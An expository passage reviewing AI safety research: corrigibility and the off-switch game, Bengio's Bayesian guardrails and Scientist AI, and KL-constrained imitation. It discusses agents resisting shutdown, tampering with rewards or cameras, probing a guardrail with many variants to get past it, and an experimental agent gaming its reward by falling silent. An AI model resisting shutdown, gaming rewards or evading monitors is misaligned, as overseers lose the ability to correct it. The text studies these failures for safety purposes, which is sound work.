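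If the robot heard a refusal anyway, it would raise the probability of catastrophe to about 1% and still expect a gain of 20. A second, independent refusal would raise the probability to 49%, and the robot would not act. The broad prior therefore allows correction in principle, but only if the robot asks twice before acting. Asking twice would add only 0.095 to its expected gain, so it wouldn't ask if the two questions together took away more than that. If the plan is irreversible, the robot has no later chance to learn.

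A broad prior over preferences also doesn't protect against a wrong model of how people make mistakes. If someone always picks expensive hotels, she may like them, or she may dislike them and choose badly every time. If both explanations predict the same choices, the robot can't tell them apart by watching her. It has to rely on its prior about human error, and if that prior is too narrow, a broad prior over preferences won't make up for it.

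Russell also argues that a robot can serve people well even if its prior leaves out their true utility function. If the prior includes a function so close to the true one that maximising it gives people 99.9% of the best achievable result, they would still do far better than by their own efforts. That is true, but being right about 99.9% of plans is not enough to guarantee such a result. If a utility function values 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly but ranks the one disastrous plan highest, a robot that maximises it will choose the disastrous plan.

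Carey adds that a prior broad enough to cover everything that might matter would be intractable. Real systems would need approximations that work in every situation where the robot's values might be wrong. The claim that a rational robot would accept being switched off is therefore strongest for a robot that is still learning, has a good model of its owner's mistakes and can easily ask before doing anything irreversible.

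### Making deference part of the goal

Other proposals don't rely on the robot being uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which an agent has no preference between shorter and longer courses of events, so it has no reason to influence when it shuts down. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* is meant to work with any goal, including a mistaken one.

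Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an impossibility result. *Corrigibility*, as Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015, requires an agent to shut down when asked, not to prevent or cause its own shutdown, to make sure that any agents it creates also obey, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal. Nayebi shows that no single reward function can guarantee all of this across a class of environments with three features:

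- shutdown gives zero reward forever, so the agent resists it whenever carrying on is worth more;
- the agent can tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the normal maximum from then on, so it does that whenever possible;
- some states that people regard as catastrophic give positive reward, so an agent may seek them out if they lead to something valuable.

The theorem applies only when the reward is a stand-in for what people want, as it usually is in practice. It doesn't refute Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because a robot that satisfied the first premise of the off-switch game would assign negative value to catastrophes and no value to a tampered reward signal.

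Nayebi proposes scoring the agent separately on five things, in descending order of weight: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. The agent still maximises a weighted total, but the largest part of that total rewards deference directly. It therefore waits even if it is certain what people want or thinks they often err. An agent that only maximises expected reward can become less willing to wait when the human has more information. Nayebi reports this finding from Garber and colleagues, who studied a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation.

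For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores and in the agent's planning. The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With a discount factor of 0.4, the bound for ten steps is about 6,400 times the bound for one. With discount factors of one half or more, which give the future more weight, designers can't satisfy the proof's conditions by increasing the safety weights alone and would also have to limit the rewards.

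An agent that always waits is also only as safe as the person it waits for. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, but the human approves everything, so a perfectly corrigible agent produces the worst possible result. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that they switch the agent off whenever their evidence makes its action look worse than shutdown.

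## The claim that a Bayesian predictor can keep AI systems safe

An agent that waits for permission relies on people to notice danger, but people can't foresee everything a capable system's actions might cause. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants a second AI system, one that only makes predictions, to look for danger instead. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and a guardrail would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

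The obvious estimate of an action's risk is the posterior predictive, which averages over all the reasoner's theories. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues use a committee of wise people to explain why averaging over theories can understate a risk. One member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which one. If she is certain of a disaster and the other 999 equally credible members rule it out, the average puts the risk at 0.1%. The highest forecast on the committee can't understate the risk, because it is at least as high as hers. Using this rule requires choosing a set of theories that includes the correct one.

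### Why the true theory stays plausible

Suppose the prior contains a grain of truth, and let w be the current posterior probability of the true theory. After an observation z, Bayes' rule changes it to

w × P*(z) / M(z)

where P*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and M(z) is the average forecast of all the theories. The proof looks at the reciprocal, 1/w:

1. Each observation multiplies the reciprocal by M(z)/P*(z).
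2. The data come from the true theory, so the average multiplier is the sum over z of P*(z) × M(z)/P*(z). This is the sum of M(z), which is at most 1.
3. The reciprocal therefore doesn't rise on average, whatever has happened so far. It behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from by holding.
4. The chance that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it were higher, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level and expect a profit. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

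With probability at least 1−δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if a reasoner gives a prior of 1/1000 to the true hypothesis that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, there is at most a 1% chance that her probability for it will ever drop below 1 in 100,000, even over an endless sequence of tosses. The observations don't have to be independent, so the result also applies to an agent whose choices affect its data.

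Bengio and colleagues show that this limit is close to the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a 1% chance, a rival theory gives it 100%, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. The observation occurs in one run out of a hundred. When it does, the probability assigned to the true theory falls about a hundredfold if its prior was small, and it never recovers.

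The committee then works as follows. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. The combined probability never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α gets a seat. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1−δ the truth has a seat at every step, and

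true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory on the committee

for every action that the agent considers.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove another bound that doesn't need α. The consistency theorems imply that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one. From then on, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm puts the risk at least as high as the true theory does. But the proof doesn't establish how much data this takes, so nobody can tell whether the guarantee already applies.

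### The price of the guarantee

Suppose the true theory has a prior of 2^(−20), about one in a million, and the designers accept a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 10^(−8), so the guardrail has to take into account theories with as little as a hundred-millionth of the combined posterior probability of the theories ranked above them. If the leading theory has half the posterior probability, this can include up to about 70 million theories, any of which can block an action.

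Some of those vetoes will be absurd. For example, a theory could match the true one except for an added clause saying that pressing a button nobody has ever pressed will cause a disaster. If the clause takes 20 bits to write and the prior halves with each bit, this theory has about a millionth of the true theory's weight, which is still a hundred times the cut-off. The two theories fit the data equally well until someone presses the button, so the guardrail never lets the agent press it. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

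A prior of 2^(−20) is also optimistically high. Under the universal prior, a theory that needs 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10^(−301), so α would have to be below 10^(−303). The committee would then include theories predicting almost any disaster that someone could describe in a sentence and that past data don't contradict. In practice nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, so the designers have to guess α, and the guarantee fails if they guess too high.

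Computing the committee is much harder than computing an approximate posterior. In his 2024 proposal, Bengio wrote that a neural network could include implausible theories, get the probabilities of plausible ones slightly wrong, or miss plausible theories altogether. The first error only makes the guardrail too cautious, and more training can correct the second. He regards missing theories as the serious danger. Sampling from the network doesn't reveal them, because the network hardly ever generates them. His partial remedy is to have the system consider every theory people have written down, so that it would miss only theories people have missed too.

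The bound also fails if no theory on the list is true. The posterior may then concentrate on a theory that predicts most of the data well but badly understates the risk, as in the earlier example of the machine with a display.

### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list marks some of the features as valuable. Each play gives one point for every valuable feature the machine has, plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All 1,024 possible lists are equally probable at the start, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule after each reward.

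If a payment is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is the average payment expected from the best of the ten machines, so the most profitable machines are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 rounds and also ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten machines. The results are averages over 10,000 games.

Bengio and colleagues included an idealized guardrail with access to the hidden list. With a strict threshold, it allowed almost no deaths. With a threshold of 10%, it allowed many, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Any guardrail that checks actions one at a time has this problem, however good its estimates are.

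The committee guardrail depended heavily on α. With α close to zero, it rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, even when the threshold was lenient. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but with the 10% threshold, early deaths eventually lost the agent more reward than the risk gained. At intermediate values of α, the committee performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The posterior predictive guardrail allowed no deaths with a strict threshold and many with a lenient one. The rule for independent data, which doesn't strictly apply to this game, was about as conservative as a committee with a low α.

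Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1024, so a 99% guarantee requires α to be below about one in 100,000. Once α reaches 1/1024, the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice, across all machines, many of them fairly safe, the committee overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But when the true risk was 50%, a committee with a large α usually underestimated it, which is the most important mistake for a guardrail to avoid.

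The game also favours the posterior predictive, because the hidden lists come from the same prior that the agent uses, so its forecasts are correct on average. The committee is more useful when the prior is poor, and the experiment didn't include such a case.

### When the record of harm is wrong

A guardrail learns about harm from records, such as sensor readings or incident reports. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in what the word "harm" refers to. Under one, the record shows whether harm happened, while under the other, "harm" means whatever the record shows. As long as the recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the odds between them never change. Even a perfect record of past harms therefore gives the reasoner no reason to prefer the first.

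Suppose an agent considers covering a camera before doing something dangerous. The second theory predicts that no harm will be recorded, so the plan is safe under that theory. The first theory still predicts harm. If α is small enough, both theories are very probably among those the guardrail consults up to the first recording failure, so the first theory's prediction can block the plan. If that theory also classes tampering with the camera as a harm, the guardrail can block the tampering itself.

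A failure could remove this protection. Suppose harm occurs but the camera misses it. If the first theory gave a 99% chance that the harm would be recorded, and the second gave 1%, the odds move against the first theory by a factor of 99. Five such incidents move them by a factor of nearly ten billion, enough to remove the first theory from a committee with a cut-off of 10^(−8). The guardrail would then assign a very low probability to tampering being harmful.

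### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a system called Scientist AI, whose central part is a Bayesian predictor. Bengio and colleagues set out the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which traces the main danger of current AI to goals that nobody chose. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals of their own, and further training rewards the models for pleasing their users. The predictor in Scientist AI should have no goals, just as the laws of physics don't favour one outcome over another.

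The designers would first change the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code would go in as facts, and everything else as a record that a particular source made a statement. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. The predictor treats the truth of the claim as an unobserved variable and estimates its probability from all the evidence. If thousands of websites said that the Earth was flat, the predictor would learn about the people who write such websites without having to conclude that the Earth is flat.

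The designers would also ensure that no training signal depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict who will win the World Cup. He could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make his prediction come true. A predictor scored only on a fixed set of past data gains nothing from influencing outcomes in this way. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks.

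Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest if it approximates the exact posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. They add that this "allows for fallibility", since limited data, a bad prior or misspecification can make the posterior wrong. An honest predictor can therefore make any error that an exact Bayesian can make.

The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the risk of releasing the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing this figure, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the chance of harm, compared with giving no answer. If it estimates a 30% chance that the release would cause harm, it withholds the figure.

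This guardrail estimates risk with the posterior predictive instead of the most alarming plausible theory. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages over both. A theory that has a posterior probability of one in a million and predicts certain disaster therefore adds only one in a million to the estimated risk. Averaging avoids most of the absurd vetoes, but it gives up the bound on the true risk, which held only when the guardrail used the most alarming plausible theory.

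### The bound on dangerous predictors

No real system can compute the exact posterior, so training will produce an imperfect predictor. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely its imperfections are to add up to something like a hidden plan. They choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

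They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network is still random. Let C be the most that training multiplies this share in any band, at any step. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is that the share of dangerous predictors within each band during training is at most C × R, so the same is true of all the bands together. With invented numbers, if R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice, so the safety case depends on their arguments that both are small.

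They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

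The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume this. One network's errors can have a common cause. For example, a predictor that has wrongly learned that slow changes in a person's mood are harmless might approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of the predictors in some band had learned this, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

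*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same argument with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^(−200). Yet Go programs routinely win, because their training rewards winning. The argument therefore also requires C to be small. A predictor's training never rewards harmful outcomes, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they were easier to reach from a random starting point.

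The absence of a reward for harm is a good reason to expect a smaller C than in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how small C is. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether anything that training responds to, such as the gradients, predicts which networks are dangerous. They also suggest searching the bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

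### Who judges the danger

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the probability of harm under the exact posterior, not under the true distribution. A predictor that makes the same errors as the posterior therefore doesn't count as dangerous, even if using it leads to harm. For example, after 998 harmless trials of a machine with a true risk of 1 in 500, one of the earlier reasoners put the risk at 1 in a million. A predictor that gave the same figure would be perfectly honest, and the guardrail would let the machine run.

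Bengio and colleagues don't dispute this. They say their theorems don't settle the separate question of whether the posterior can identify the relevant hazards from the data.

The safety argument must therefore also assume that the exact posterior is itself an adequate guardrail, meaning that deploying it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by no more than the permitted amount over the whole period of use. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds by 0.05 and the increases add up, the total increase is 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 150. If the exact posterior is not an adequate guardrail, most predictors very close to it will probably be dangerous too. R would then be near 1, and the bound would be useless for the predictors that good training produces.

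If the assumption holds, there is a simpler guarantee that needs neither C nor R. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. The theorem about dangerous predictors adds some protection in case training produces a dangerous predictor before reaching that point.

### A neutral prior

Bengio and colleagues also assume a broad prior that nobody has designed to bring about particular outcomes. They suggest one that favours causal models with short descriptions. One objection is that such a prior may favour hypotheses in which intelligent beings manipulate the predictor's forecasts. They reply that if a hypothesis about a malicious agent dominated the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain the data. Such a hypothesis would also make the guardrail more cautious, because it would predict the harm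 that the agent would do.

This reply is reasonable if the malicious agent is inside the world that the predictor describes. It doesn't fully answer Christiano's argument, in which the hypothesis forecasts whatever the manipulators choose to write. At the decisive moment they would write that the action is safe, which would lower the estimated risk. Asking for explanations might still expose them, but only if the explanations describe how the hypothesis produces its forecasts.

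The prior must also include a correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that people can express every known scientific theory in natural language, mathematics or code, which makes it plausible that the prior includes such a model. But a correct model of the whole world could be enormously long, and a prior that favours short descriptions would give it a tiny weight. The deployed predictor is also part of the world it describes. The design handles this by treating each released answer as an outside intervention and having the predictor estimate what would happen if the system gave that answer.

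### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and from deliberate misuse by people. They also leave aside manipulated training data, attacks through carefully designed questions, agents built around the predictor, and interactions between predictors. Someone still has to define the harmful event, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

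One objection is that real posteriors are approximate and data are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can use wide safety margins and give no answer when it is very uncertain. This helps when the predictor's estimates reflect its uncertainty, but not when a poor prior or a missing hypothesis has made it confident. The reply also assumes that giving no answer is safe, which it may not be if, say, a hospital is waiting for a forecast. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

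Audience members raised other doubts at Bengio's 2025 talk. One asked who would decide what counts as harm, and Bengio answered that this should be a social choice, ideally a democratic one. Another asked how the system could tell true statements from false ones when attackers can plant text online. He said that only statements known to be true would be entered as facts, and anything else would be entered as a record of who said what. That should stop the system from treating a single planted lie as a fact, but it doesn't protect against someone who corrupts the software that sorts the data.

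A third questioner asked which part of the plan would probably be hardest. Bengio pointed to the unobserved variables, which get their meaning from sentences such as "this action will hurt someone". The meaning a sentence has in the network could drift from its ordinary meaning. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested testing for it. If it did, the predictor could give a perfectly calibrated answer to a different question from the one asked.

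He also claimed that when the finished system is highly confident, people can trust it, even though it may sometimes fail to reveal what it knows. The formal result behind this is weaker, showing only that with more training, cases where the predictor is confident and the exact posterior is not become rare among the questions that come up in use. An agent trying to get past the guardrail doesn't ask typical questions. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a million, an agent that tries ten million variants will find about ten that pass. Bengio and colleagues had already listed this as an open problem in their work on the committee, and Bengio said in his talk that the agents themselves would need to be designed so that they don't exploit the guardrail.

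### Staying close to a trusted person

A Bayesian predictor could also restrain an agent by imitating someone trustworthy. Developers of language models already do something similar when they train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward while penalizing KL divergence from the original model. This is meant to keep the agent from doing anything the people it imitates wouldn't do.

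Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why limiting an agent's divergence from an imitator of a trusted person can fail, even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator has limited data and gives pressing it a 1% chance. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button diverges from the imitator by 4.6 nats, which a limit of 10 nats would allow, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

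Their main theorem shows that this problem persists however much data the imitator has. It assumes a universal prior over the ways the person might behave, and the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Choose an event that is easy to describe and has never happened, such as the clock reaching the year 2040.
2. Give every hypothesis about the person a twin. The twin predicts the same behaviour until the event, and from then on predicts actions that earn the agent close to the maximum reward.
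3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. This covers the agent's goal, the event and a few technical details, so the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Until the event happens, both fit the data equally well, so the evidence never reduces the twin's relative weight.
5. Once it happens, the agent can switch to the rewarding behaviour for good, at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence.

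If Δ is 60 bits, any limit above about 42 nats over the agent's lifetime allows it to switch, even if the person would never behave that way. This is dangerous if, as Cohen and colleagues expect for advanced agents, the surest way to get the maximum reward is to take control of the reward from people.

More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

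Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse. Even if the imitation of the person were perfect, the agent would then raise the probability only of actions that maximise its reward. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives probability zero.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies were, as rated by another model. Mixtral played the student and was also the model that the agent had to stay close to. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

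The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because the student then soon goes silent too and an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since after a few silent turns the original model also gives silence a high probability. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real teachers would stay silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you".

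Another language model compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. The silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total budget, and with 20 nats it was more common, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small limit per token is therefore not reassuring in a long conversation.

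The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here, but the experiment doesn't show that the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple, which the theorem relies on for its ideal imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that uses the same kind of committee as the cautious guardrail. It gives each action the lowest probability that any theory on the committee assigns to it. Suppose one theory assigns probability 0.3 to the person it imitates turning left and 0.7 to turning right, while another assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.1, turns right with probability 0.7, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true theory is on the committee, the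 imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so requiring an AI system to stay close to the imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person.

The requirement on α and the danger of overcaution are the same as before. If the theories disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability and the agent can only ask for help. An earlier theorem implies that these requests become rare in the long run. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the committee, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant theories.
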